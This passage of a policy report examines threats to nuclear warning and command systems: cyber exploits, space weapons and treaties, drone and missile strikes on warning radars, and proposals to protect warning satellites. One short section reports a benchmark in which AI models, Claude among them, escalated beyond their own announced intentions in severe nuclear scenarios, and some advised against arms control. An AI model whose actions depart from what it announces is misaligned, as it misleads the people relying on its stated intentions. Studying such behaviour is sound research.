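No treatment in the human wargame included a pledge to leave NC3 alone, so teams could use the exploit without breaking their word. A real pledge would give them some reason to hold back, but the temptation would still be very strong. More than four in five teams with an exploit used it after the invasion, and those teams included nuclear and cyber experts. Fear of the enemy's exploit roughly halved teams' use of their own in the first crisis but did not reduce it in the second. Players also valued secrecy, which would make it easier to break a pledge without getting caught. Schneider and colleagues warn that a norm of restraint may be hard to reach.

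In the same games, however, 91% of teams did not use nuclear weapons after the invasion, even though their enemy was considering using them first. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use them. A promise about hacking would lack two advantages of the taboo on nuclear weapons, which is decades old and impossible to break in secret.

A promise would be more likely to work if states agreed to stay out of each other's networks even before a crisis, rather than only agreeing not to attack through them. Fewer leaders would then have an exploit ready when they are most tempted to use it. Some teams invented an exploit, which suggests that leaders without one may still order an attack. But access to a well-defended network can take years to prepare, so an order given during a crisis would probably come too late. Schneider and colleagues also recommend building less centralised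 networks, which would help whether or not states keep their promises.

Payne's models had made no pledge, but they did announce their intentions. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the hidden scale, which runs from nuclear demonstrations to a limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This suggests that a model's restraint in a mild test may not last in a severe one. It is poor evidence about how a government would behave, because the rules rewarded going further than announced.

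The benchmark also asked models whether a state should cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM and Gemini recommended against cooperating in about 70% of their answers. In a small follow-up that allowed other answers, 14 of 24 responses proposed cooperating on conditions instead of simply cooperating or refusing. Such conditions would be hard to apply to cyber operations because a rival can hide them.

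## The Outer Space Treaty and Russia's suspected nuclear anti-satellite weapon

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty binds all nine nuclear-armed states, while each of the accidents agreements binds only two, as New START did before it expired. The Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit but does not specifically ban other ways of attacking a satellite. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a weapon that would violate the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

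### What the treaty forbids

Article IV, which appears in full in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), bars parties from placing in orbit any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The ban applies once the weapon enters orbit, so a state can design and build a nuclear weapon for use in space, and launch an unarmed satellite to test the parts, without breaking the treaty.

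The ban also doesn't apply to missiles that only pass through space, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains. A state could therefore launch a nuclear warhead from the ground and explode it beside a satellite without placing it in orbit. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty does ban nuclear explosions in space, but China never signed it, according to Ford's *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2020). Ford was a US assistant secretary of state at the time and wrote as a critic of Russia and China.

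The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. The term is usually read to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not conventional missiles, lasers, jammers or malware. Article IV bans the testing of "any type of weapons" on the Moon, so the drafters could have written an equally broad ban for orbit but chose a narrower one. That choice is hard to reconcile with some analysts' argument that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out every kind of weapon in space.

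Two other articles give satellites some protection. Article III applies international law to space, including the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. Article IX requires a state to consult others before any activity in space that it has reason to believe would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities. This duty depends on the activity's effect, whatever the weapon, so it could cover a laser carried by a satellite. But it requires only consultation, which a state planning a surprise attack would skip. States could also dispute whether operating a military warning satellite is a peaceful activity, although the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive.

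The treaty gives nobody the right to check what a satellite carries. Article XII allows visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to objects in orbit. Experts think the treaty needs updating, according to PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons* (2026). An amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

The best evidence of what such a weapon would do comes from the Starfish Prime test of 1962, in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion affected communications and electricity in Hawaii, permanently disabled at least seven satellites and damaged others over the following weeks, according to *“Astropolitics” and weaponisation of space* (Ancona, 2025).

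With no air to carry a blast wave, most of the energy leaves the explosion as X-rays. These reach every satellite in view within a fraction of a second and can damage electronics, but their intensity falls with the square of the distance. A satellite 35,000 kilometres from the explosion receives about 1/1,200 of the energy that reaches a satellite 1,000 kilometres away.

Electrons do the slower damage. The radioactive debris emits huge numbers of them, and the Earth's magnetic field traps them in belts around the planet. Any satellite whose orbit crosses the belts absorbs more radiation on each pass, even if it was behind the Earth when the weapon exploded. Satellites without heavy shielding could fail over weeks or months.

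America's main warning satellites would have a fair chance of surviving a nuclear explosion in low orbit, because they orbit far above it and are hardened against radiation. Satellites in highly elliptical orbits, including Russia's own warning satellites, come much closer to the Earth on each circuit and could pass through the radiation belts. The low-orbit satellites the Pentagon wants to add would be the most exposed, and their large number would not protect them, because a single explosion could damage many of them at once.

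The weapon would also damage the attacker's own satellites and those of neutral countries. Ancona puts the number of commercial and military objects in orbit at nearly 14,000 in June 2025. Such an indiscriminate weapon is poorly suited to disabling one warning satellite, and makes more sense as a threat or a last resort for a state that depends on space less than its enemy does. Officers who detected a nuclear explosion while losing contact with their satellites would have good reason to suspect a first strike.

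### The accusation and the votes of 2024

On 14 February 2024, Mike Turner, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, publicly warned of a "serious national security threat" and asked President Biden to declassify the details. The next day the White House spokesman, John Kirby, confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty but had not deployed it. US officials later described it as a satellite carrying a nuclear device. Vladimir Putin replied on 20 February that Russia was "categorically against" placing nuclear weapons in space.

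The officials linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched two years earlier into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, but they did not say that it carried a warhead. Russia said it was testing electronics under radiation. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, disputed this, saying that no other spacecraft used that region and that its radiation was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia had described. This casts doubt on Russia's explanation, but the satellite could be part of some other secret project, and the intelligence behind the accusation remains classified. In April 2025 Reuters reported that companies tracking Cosmos 2553 had seen it tumbling, which suggested that it had stopped working.

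In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty does not ban building weapons designed for orbit, a gap their draft resolution would have addressed by also calling on states not to develop them. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft.

Russia and China had tried to widen the draft to cover all weapons in space. In May Russia proposed its own text to do this, which received seven of the nine votes it needed, with seven against and one abstention. The United States argued that Russia would have had no reason for its veto of the original draft if it had no plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The veto is evidence against Russia, but weaker than the United States suggested, because Russia also objected that the draft singled out nuclear weapons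 and did nothing about the conventional ones it expected from the United States. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a non-binding resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space by a large majority, with Russia voting against.

Article IV plainly covers a nuclear weapon in orbit, and Russia does not claim otherwise. The main problems are that other states lack a way to find out what a Russian satellite carries and cannot act through the Security Council against a member with a veto.

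The narrow wording matters more for what happened in 2026. According to *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026), the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced on 14 September that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons", the first such admission by any government. Meink would not describe them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security research organisation, suggested on X that they might be jammers. A day later the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, spoke of defending troops against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) takes this to mean that the United States might disable other countries' satellites when they support military operations. That is worrying because warning satellites, which detect missile launches, can also support conventional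 missile defence.

China went further in late October, when it fired a weapon from an orbiting satellite, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Reuters' sources said that the weapon was meant to intercept a missile launched from Earth, and that it was unclear whether it had worked. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, confirms the test in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026), but he describes the ground launch as an attempt to hide it, so the missile may not have been the target. Article IV of the treaty bans the nuclear weapon that Russia denies building, but it permits the weapon that China fired and those that the United States admits to having, unless they are nuclear, which nobody has suggested.

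### The pledge not to test anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including Russians. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including Canada, Japan and every member of the European Union. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France had joined, and the United States was the only participant that had ever destroyed a satellite in a missile test, which three other countries have also done. China and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution in December 2022 that called on all states to stop these tests.

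Ancona describes an earlier Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests in the 1980s, and a temporary ban that the US Congress imposed after an American test in 1985 left more than 250 pieces of trackable debris. Neither led to a lasting agreement.

The pledge is easy to check, since a destroyed satellite leaves debris that many countries can track, but it is very narrow. A state that has made the pledge can still keep its anti-satellite missiles, build more and use them in a war. It can test a missile by aiming at an empty point in space, as Russia did in April 2020. It can also jam a satellite, hack it or dazzle it with a laser, since the pledge does not cover attacks that leave the satellite intact. China could have made the pledge and still carried out its October test, because the weapon came from orbit.

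The benefit for warning satellites is indirect. Ford wrote in 2020 that China was probably developing missiles able to reach geosynchronous orbit, where the main American warning satellites are. A military that has never hit a target at that altitude should be less confident that it can. If the pledge held, it would also spare those satellites the debris from tests, which would stay in orbit almost indefinitely at that altitude.

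### Defining a space weapon

A treaty banning all space weapons would need to define "space weapon", and American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a definition in the late 1970s. President Carter wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in November 1977 that Soviet anti-satellite tests were a growing concern, and talks followed in 1978 and 1979. According to Ford, the talks ran into trouble over technical definitions and over Moscow's demand that any agreement cover the American space shuttle. The Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle at the time.

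Ford argues that no definition can work, because almost anything that manoeuvres in space can destroy a satellite by running into it. The speeds involved make this plausible. A one-kilogram tool that meets a satellite at 10 kilometres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 1 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 50 million joules

which is about the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. A definition based on what an object is able to do would therefore catch many harmless spacecraft. A repair satellite that can replace another satellite's fuel tank can also break or capture it. A definition narrow enough to exempt repair satellites would miss some weapons, and one limited to objects in orbit would miss every missile, laser and jammer on the ground.

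Negotiators could define weapons by their purpose instead, but outsiders cannot see a purpose. In 2017 Russia launched Cosmos 2519, which it called an inspection satellite. Cosmos 2519 released a smaller satellite, which showed it could manoeuvre around another spacecraft and then fired an object at about 250 kilometres per hour. Ford regards this as a weapon test. The suspicion is reasonable, because inspection does not obviously require firing anything, but it rests on the satellite's behaviour and would have been hard to prove before the satellite fired the object.

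Meink's announcement suggests that Ford overstates the problem. If the United States can declare that it has weapons in orbit, it must have some idea of what counts as one. States probably know which of their own satellites are weapons, and verifying what other states say about theirs is harder.

### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China proposed the Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT) in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban parties from placing weapons of any kind in space, or threatening or using force against another party's satellites. The ban on force would matter more for warning satellites because it would cover a missile or a damaging laser fired from the ground.

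Ford objects that the draft's definition of a weapon is unworkable, that the draft has no verification system, and that it would let Russia and China keep building ground-based anti-satellite weapons while stopping the United States from putting its own in orbit. The last two objections describe the draft accurately. But the American test pledge also lets a country keep the missiles it has stopped testing, and each side has proposed the restraint that would limit it less.

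China still defends the draft. On 21 October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a General Assembly committee that voluntary rules had failed to stop the weaponisation of space, and cited the American announcement. Li called the PPWT the only legal text available and said China would welcome work to improve it, according to *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese disarmament ambassador calls for preventing an arms race and weaponisation in outer space"), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Li was right that the test pledge had not kept weapons out of orbit, though it was never meant to. The speech looked less convincing after China's own test became public, because placing that weapon in orbit would probably have broken the treaty China was recommending.

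The table compares how the treaty, the pledge and the draft treat the main ways of attacking a satellite. It omits the UN Charter, which limits the use of force whatever the means.

| Means of attack | Outer Space Treaty | Test pledge | Russian–Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon in orbit | Bans placement | Does not apply | Bans placement and use |
| Conventional weapon in orbit | No specific ban | Does not apply | Bans placement and use |
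| Missile from the ground | No specific ban on conventional warheads | Bans destructive tests | Bans use, allows possession |
| Laser, jammer or malware | No specific ban | Does not apply | Bans use that damages a satellite, allows possession; temporary jamming is unclear |

### Rules about behaviour in orbit

Ford and many Western governments prefer norms of behaviour, which apply to what an operator does with a satellite and avoid the question of whether it is a weapon. A UN expert group similarly concluded in 1993 that whether space technology is harmful depends on how states use it. Another group agreed in 2013 that states should share more information about their space programmes and warn one another of risky manoeuvres.

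Norms alone may be too weak. West and Doucet (2022), in *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, examined 56 arms control agreements and found that most combine limits on hardware with rules about behaviour. West and Doucet want both for space because they doubt that norms can keep the peace among rivals preparing to fight there.

A norm against approaching another country's satellite without permission would suit warning satellites well, because the owner can see the approach and has time to object before any damage occurs. It would not address attacks by lasers or hackers on the ground. It could also make the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit harder to verify, because inspecting a suspicious Russian satellite might require flying close to it. An exception for inspections would help, but Cosmos 2519 shows how easily a state could abuse one.

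### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats at the UN have discussed an arms race in space since the early 1980s with little result. A working group on norms ended in 2023 without a report. Russia blamed the idea of "responsible behaviour", which it considered fatally flawed, according to *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (2025) by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute. The delegations did agree that international law applies in space.

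The General Assembly then approved two new groups, one favoured by Western states and one by Russia, before replacing both with a single group for 2024 to 2028. According to *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group is to make recommendations on all aspects of the subject and hold two five-day sessions a year from 2025. According to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only*, the dispute continued at the first session, in April 2025, which stalled over whether to seek binding law or voluntary measures and whether to restrict weapons or behaviour. West and a co-author saw only cautious progress at the second session that July, and noted that delegations had avoided some of the main threats.

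The third session, in July 2026, had a more practical agenda. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), a notice for a meeting held alongside the session, lists destructive activities, self-restraint, close approaches and the protection of civilian services as topics. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) urges states to give notice of launches and manoeuvres, avoid close approaches without consent and promise not to deliberately create large amounts of debris.

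Several delegations wanted special protection for satellites that provide essential civilian or humanitarian services. The foundation suggested that states could identify these satellites in the UN's existing register of space objects. Like the UN cyber norm on critical infrastructure, a rule protecting civilian services would probably leave out military warning satellites, even though losing one in a crisis could endanger far more civilians than losing a weather satellite. If states agreed to put warning satellites off limits, they could use the register to identify those too.

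The group had agreed on very little by the end of its second year of meetings, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense. West told Breaking Defense that the rival powers seemed to be living in two different worlds. The group has four more sessions, in 2027 and 2028.

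## Strikes on Russian warning radars and proposals to put warning systems off limits

While diplomats in Geneva argued about weapons in orbit, Ukrainian drones attacked two ground sites in Russia's nuclear warning network in May 2024, and Iran damaged a large missile-warning radar in Qatar in 2026. Russia and the United States had both said that such attacks might lead them to use nuclear weapons, but neither country used them.

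### Armavir and Orsk

Ukrainian drones hit the Armavir site in southern Russia on 22 or 23 May (accounts differ). The site has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one radar. On 26 May another drone flew more than 1,800 kilometres to a similar radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Images showed signs of fire around that site but no damage to the radar. The defence news site The War Zone (2024) thought the Armavir strike was the first of its kind on Russia's strategic defences.

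A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News (2024), that Ukraine's military intelligence service was responsible for the strikes. The official said the aim was to reduce Russia's ability to track Ukrainian activity in the south, including drones and missiles. A US official denied that the radars had played any part in the war.

Geometry suggests that each was partly right about Armavir. A radar cannot see below its horizon, so at a distance d the lowest height it can see is roughly

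h ≈ d² / 2R

where R is the radius of the Earth, enlarged to about 8,500 kilometres to allow for the bending of radio waves. Western Crimea is about 600 kilometres from Armavir, which gives a height of 21 kilometres. Drones fly far below that, but a ballistic missile such as the American-supplied ATACMS can climb above it. Acton's more detailed calculations, which Liang describes, also found that the radar could detect missile launches against a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and would see drones or aircraft only in unlikely conditions. Orsk is about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. At that distance the lowest visible height is more than 130 kilometres, and the radar faces the wrong way. When the Post asked why Ukraine had chosen such a remote site, the official replied that Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine".

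Acton (2024) notes in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that ATACMS missiles were getting through Russian defences with little trouble while the Armavir radar still worked. The military gain from striking the radar was therefore small.

The United States told Ukraine it was concerned about the strikes, and the US official feared that Russia might think it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack. On 25 May the Russian senator Dmitry Rogozin acknowledged the Armavir strike and speculated that the United States had known about it or even directed it. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed the United States for failing to prevent the attacks. Three days later Acton saw no sign that Russia had responded.

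Ukraine went on attacking Russian radars. It hit 128 air-defence systems and radars in December 2025 alone, according to a Ukrainian minister quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Historic high* (2026), though these were mostly ordinary military targets. Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility* (2026) reports that Ukraine confirmed a strike in November 2026 on a site in the Smolensk region that gathers intelligence on air and space activity. The site has no established role in nuclear warning. Ukraine had taken a bolder step in June 2025, when it used hidden drones to attack Russian airbases. Its security service said it had hit 41 aircraft of the strategic air force, which includes the bombers that carry Russian nuclear weapons.

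### The radar in Qatar

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first weeks of the war, Iran and its allies struck at least ten radar sites used by the United States and its partners, according to ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck at least 10 times* (2026). Most of these radars guide missile defences. Iran appears to have destroyed one in Jordan, an AN/TPY-2, which is the main sensor for a battery of THAAD interceptors.

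The closest parallel to Armavir is the AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar. It belongs to the same family as the radars in Greenland and Britain that would help confirm a nuclear attack on the United States. Iran hit at least one of its three faces on the first day of the war, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The Aviationist (2026) reported that photographs published in April suggested more damage than satellite images had shown.

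But Qatar bought its radar mainly to watch for missiles from within the region, and neither Iran nor the Houthi forces in Yemen have nuclear weapons. The loss mattered to the United States, which treats the radar as part of its worldwide missile defences, but American satellites and other radars could still detect a Russian or Chinese attack. The strike on Armavir was more dangerous because that radar's main purpose was to warn Russia of a nuclear attack.

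Iran also hit satellite dishes at bases in Bahrain and Qatar. There is no known attack on a warning satellite in either war, but a satellite is useless if its data cannot reach a command post. The strikes on radars and dishes were part of a much wider campaign. Small Wars Journal's *The American Military Base* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 228 damaged structures or systems, including fuel depots and barracks, at 15 US sites.

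### Nuclear threats instead of rules

The American threat dates from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy from President Trump's first term. The review reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances". These could include non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or "warning and attack assessment capabilities", according to a passage quoted by NTI. President Biden's administration neither repeated the threat nor ruled it out. On 3 March 2026, three days after Iran damaged the radar in Qatar, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that the first-term policy was "very good" and that he planned no formal new review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The head of STRATCOM said in August that public policy had not changed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding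 options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was then reviewing its internal guidance on using nuclear weapons and did not intend to publish the result.

Russia's doctrine contained a similar condition when Ukraine attacked the radars, and the version approved that November kept it. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) permits nuclear use after an adversary's actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, an obvious reference to Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

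The threats did not protect the radars in either war. Nuclear war would be far out of proportion to the loss of one radar, so Ukraine and Iran had good reason to doubt the threats. Each was also under heavy attack already by the state that had made the threat. Acton had warned in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that other countries might dismiss the American threat as bluster.

These failures do not prove that the threats are useless, because deterrence leaves little evidence when it works. No state has destroyed another's satellite in war, and fear of nuclear retaliation may be one reason. Vague wording also helped the governments that made the threats. Russia could decide that one damaged radar would not disrupt its nuclear forces, and the United States could decide that the attack in Qatar was not "significant", another condition in the 2018 review. A precise trigger would have forced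 each government to either retaliate with nuclear weapons or publicly back down.

But vague threats also lead attackers to think that small strikes are safe. A country that hits one radar and sees no nuclear response may hit another. At some point the owner really will fear for its deterrent, but neither side knows in advance when. Acton argues that governments should take Russia's threat seriously rather than literally. Even without using nuclear weapons, Russia could put its forces on higher alert to stop further attacks, which would raise the chance of an accident or a misunderstanding.

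The Armavir strike also led Acton to oppose any further loosening of the limits on Ukraine's use of American weapons inside Russia. Such limits would do little to prevent similar attacks, because Ukraine used its own drones at Armavir. General limits also protect Russian troops and airbases that Ukraine has good reason to attack. A supplier could instead forbid the use of its weapons and intelligence against nuclear warning sites alone. Ukraine could still attack those sites by itself, but Washington would have a better answer when Moscow accused it of directing the strikes.

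### How a conventional attack becomes a nuclear crisis

Acton's worry about Armavir comes from a wider theory of entanglement. Its central idea is the incidental attack, in which one state, possibly with no nuclear plans, strikes a shared system to gain an advantage in a conventional war and also weakens the other side's nuclear command network.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) names three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. To illustrate all three, suppose the United States fires conventional hypersonic gliders at Chinese bases during a war over Taiwan. China's ground radars would mostly miss them, but its warning satellites could detect the launches and alert the bases. The United States therefore blinds one of the satellites with a laser.

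The most familiar danger, which Acton calls crisis instability, is that Chinese leaders may fear they could no longer detect a nuclear attack in time to launch their missiles, and so feel pressure to use them early. This danger has grown since Acton described it. In 2019 China appeared to be considering whether to adopt a launch-under-attack posture, and in April 2026 a US Air Force general told a House subcommittee that China was moving towards one (Gebara, 2026).

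In what Acton calls misinterpreted warning, Chinese leaders might be confident that enough of their missiles would survive a nuclear strike. But they take the laser attack as a sign that a strike is coming, because they know an attacker would want to blind them first. They might send mobile missiles out of their garrisons, and American officers might misread this as preparation for a Chinese strike.

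The third danger, the damage-limitation window, could arise if China attacked American satellites that help intercept Chinese conventional missiles. The United States would need the same satellites to intercept nuclear missiles, so American leaders might conclude that they were losing their chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war. Some would argue for destroying Chinese missiles while the United States still could.

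The first two dangers arose in a mild form at Armavir. Russia could still detect an attack with its other radars and some working satellites, but it could not be sure that Ukraine would stop at two sites. Acton did not believe that Washington had ordered the strikes, but thought that suspicious Russian leaders might believe it had.

Leaders in Moscow and Washington did not treat damage to a warning radar as the start of a nuclear war, which is some evidence against the theory, at least for small attacks. But neither attacker had nuclear weapons. In a war between the United States and China, a country whose warning satellite was blinded would face an enemy that could follow up with a nuclear strike. Several sensors might also fail within an hour, leaving much less time to investigate.

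### Satellites with several jobs

A warning satellite detects a missile's heat whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. American ones also detect wildfires and volcanoes, as Shabbir (2026) notes in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*. A military that receives this data will use it in a conventional war, which gives the enemy a non-nuclear reason to attack the satellite. A country can also give its adversary's satellites a conventional role by deploying a new weapon. Acton pointed out in 2019 that American hypersonic gliders would do this to Russian and perhaps Chinese warning satellites, even if Russia and China had built them only for nuclear warning.

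Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, would add to the problem. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would have to destroy missiles in the few minutes after launch while their engines are still burning, so they would need warning data almost immediately. A Russian or Chinese planner who wanted to be sure of getting missiles through would have a strong reason to blind the sensors first.

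Russia's doctrine lists missile defences and "strike systems in space" among the main military risks that its nuclear forces exist to counter. The same warning satellite can be a safeguard against accidental war, as Washington can argue, and part of a shield that might stop Russian retaliation, as Moscow can argue. No inspection could settle the dispute, because both descriptions are true.

Some nuclear command networks rely partly on systems that civilians also use, an arrangement Shabbir calls "hybrid NC3". GPS provides timing for nuclear forces and navigation for billions of people, and India uses radars at commercial airports in parts of its command structure. Ukraine's military relies on Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service. If a government connected such a service to its nuclear network, an enemy trying to cut off troops in the field might also disrupt nuclear communications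 without knowing it.

Shabbir proposes that governments formally classify all space systems integrated into NC3 as strategic infrastructure, whoever owns them, and develop norms against targeting them. The classification could do harm because some of these systems also have conventional uses. GPS, for example, guides ordinary bombs, and Russian forces routinely jam it in Ukraine. If the United States declared GPS part of its nuclear deterrent, it would have to either treat routine jamming as a nuclear matter or undermine the classification by ignoring it. Shabbir's proposal that private operators disclose risks and meet encryption standards is more useful, because it would make the systems harder to attack without designating more of them as part of the nuclear deterrent.

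### Many satellites or a clear line

Damage to large radars strengthens the case for moving sensors into space, The War Zone argues, and the Pentagon wants many of them in low orbits. A satellite at height h can see a fraction of the Earth's surface given by

f = h / 2(R + h)

where R is now the Earth's true radius, 6,371 kilometres. From geosynchronous orbit the fraction is 42%, so a handful of satellites can cover most of the planet, but losing even one matters. From 1,000 kilometres up it is about 7%. If 100 satellites were spread evenly at that height, about seven could see a given missile field at any moment, and each would pass out of view in less than 20 minutes.

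An attacker would have to disable all seven satellites at once to hide a launch there. Other satellites would soon move in to close the gap, though a few minutes could be enough to hide most of an engine's burn. But the sudden loss of seven satellites would itself be a clear warning. Destroying one or two, whether deliberately or in a conventional battle, would barely affect the network, so its owner would have much less reason to panic.

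The low-orbit satellites would still be vulnerable to some attacks. If they all ran the same software, an intruder could use one flaw to disable the whole constellation, and a nuclear explosion in low orbit could damage many of them at once. Dispersal also makes it much harder to put warning satellites off limits. States could do so fairly simply for six named satellites, but a promise to spare hundreds that also track conventional missiles or pass targeting data to troops would shield a large part of the American war effort.

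On balance, dispersal is still worth having because it works without anyone's consent, whereas the clear line has no effect until rivals agree to respect it. The two could also support each other. If the low-orbit satellites took over the tracking of conventional missiles, the high ones could go back to being mainly nuclear warning satellites, and an enemy would gain less by attacking them in a conventional war. But no commander would willingly ignore useful data from the high satellites, and a rival could not check a promise to ignore it.

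### Who would sign a pledge

The fullest recent case for a pledge is *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (Cleobury and Mennesson, 2025), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. It proposes a political declaration by the United States, Russia and China not to target one another's NC3 satellites. This could begin with a unilateral American statement, as the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests did, and lead to a joint one. Cleobury and Mennesson consider a simple declaration by one or two countries the most realistic near-term outcome.

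They expect China to be the most reluctant, because the United States has the most satellites of this kind and would seem to gain the most. China would probably want a wider package, perhaps including limits on anti-satellite testing. But China's interest is changing, because a country that plans to launch on warning needs its own warning satellites much more than one that plans to absorb a strike and retaliate later. Russia has so few working satellites that losing even one would be serious. Both therefore have more to gain from a pledge than one would expect from the number of satellites they have, but Golden Dome gives them a new reason to refuse. China and Russia might ask for limits on the shield in return, but Washington is unlikely to agree to them while it is building the shield.

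Cleobury and Mennesson also cite as a precedent a tacit Cold War agreement between Washington and Moscow not to target each other's nuclear infrastructure. Such an agreement is hard to reconcile with Canopy Wing, the American programme to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. The superpowers' promise not to interfere with satellites used for verification is a better precedent because it was written down.

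A pledge among the three powers would not have prevented any of the attacks on radars described here. Ukraine and Iran would not have signed it, and they hit radars and dishes on the ground. The pledge would cover most of the countries able to destroy a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, but many more can jam its signals, hack its operator or send a drone into its ground station. A useful pledge would also cover ground stations and include a promise not to help other countries attack them.

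### Which satellites, and how anyone would know

Governments do not officially identify many of their NC3 satellites. Warning satellites are the easiest to list because rivals already know roughly where they are and what they do. Communications satellites are harder to list because one satellite may carry both launch orders and routine military traffic. A pledge limited to named warning satellites would leave out important communications links, but a government could sign it without revealing how its orders reach missile crews.

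Each country would have to monitor compliance with its own sensors. A missile attack would be obvious from the launch and the debris. If a laser dazzled a satellite, the owner would see the sensor flood with light and might work out the laser's direction. A cyberattack could look like a software fault for days. Satellites also fail on their own, as some of Russia's warning satellites may have done in 2025. If that had happened in a crisis, Russian officers would have had to decide quickly whether someone had broken the pledge.

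Shabbir recommends agreements to notify other countries of incidents in space and claims that no equivalent of the Cold War's crisis channels exists for such incidents. This claim overlooks the 1971 accidents agreement, which requires the United States and Russia to report interference, though extending that duty to China would fill a gap.

### Keep-out zones

A keep-out zone would forbid other countries' spacecraft from coming within a set distance of a protected satellite. This would avoid arguments about motive, because the approach itself would be the breach, and other countries could observe the approach.

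The zones would work best in geosynchronous orbit, where satellites move slowly relative to one another. A spacecraft drifting at one degree a day, or about 736 kilometres, would take more than three hours to cross a zone 100 kilometres deep. That is enough time for a telephone call and perhaps for the protected satellite to move. Some satellites already sit less than 100 kilometres apart, so the zone would need to be smaller or exempt existing neighbours. In low orbit, two satellites on crossing paths can approach each other at 10 kilometres per second and would cover 100 kilometres in ten seconds. A zone there would give no useful warning, and hundreds of them would obstruct ordinary traffic.

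Zones around warning satellites would suit Russia's less well than American and Chinese ones, because a zone around a satellite in an elongated orbit would move through crowded regions at high speed. Russia might accept zones that applied only on the high part of the orbit. The United States would also have to give up some of the inspections its satellites make of others in geosynchronous orbit. Lasers and jammers could still be used against the warning satellites from outside the zones.

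Acton has suggested another limit based on distance, a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above an agreed altitude. Russia and China have refused to stop destructive missile tests altogether, but this ban would let them keep testing against low targets, so they would give up less. The ban would protect satellites in high orbits mainly by leaving attackers unsure whether their weapons would work there. Acton expected it to be very hard to define and implement, and thought states should start with precautions they could take alone. The Pentagon, for instance, could make one senior official responsible for checking whether a planned conventional strike would also hit part of an enemy's nuclear warning system.

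## False missile alarms and the use of AI in warning

A warning system can produce false alarms even when nobody attacks it. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet systems reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Officers recognised each alarm as false, mostly because they had other information that the fault had not affected. AI could make such alarms rarer, but it could also remove the independent information that officers need to recognise them.

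### A simulated attack on live screens

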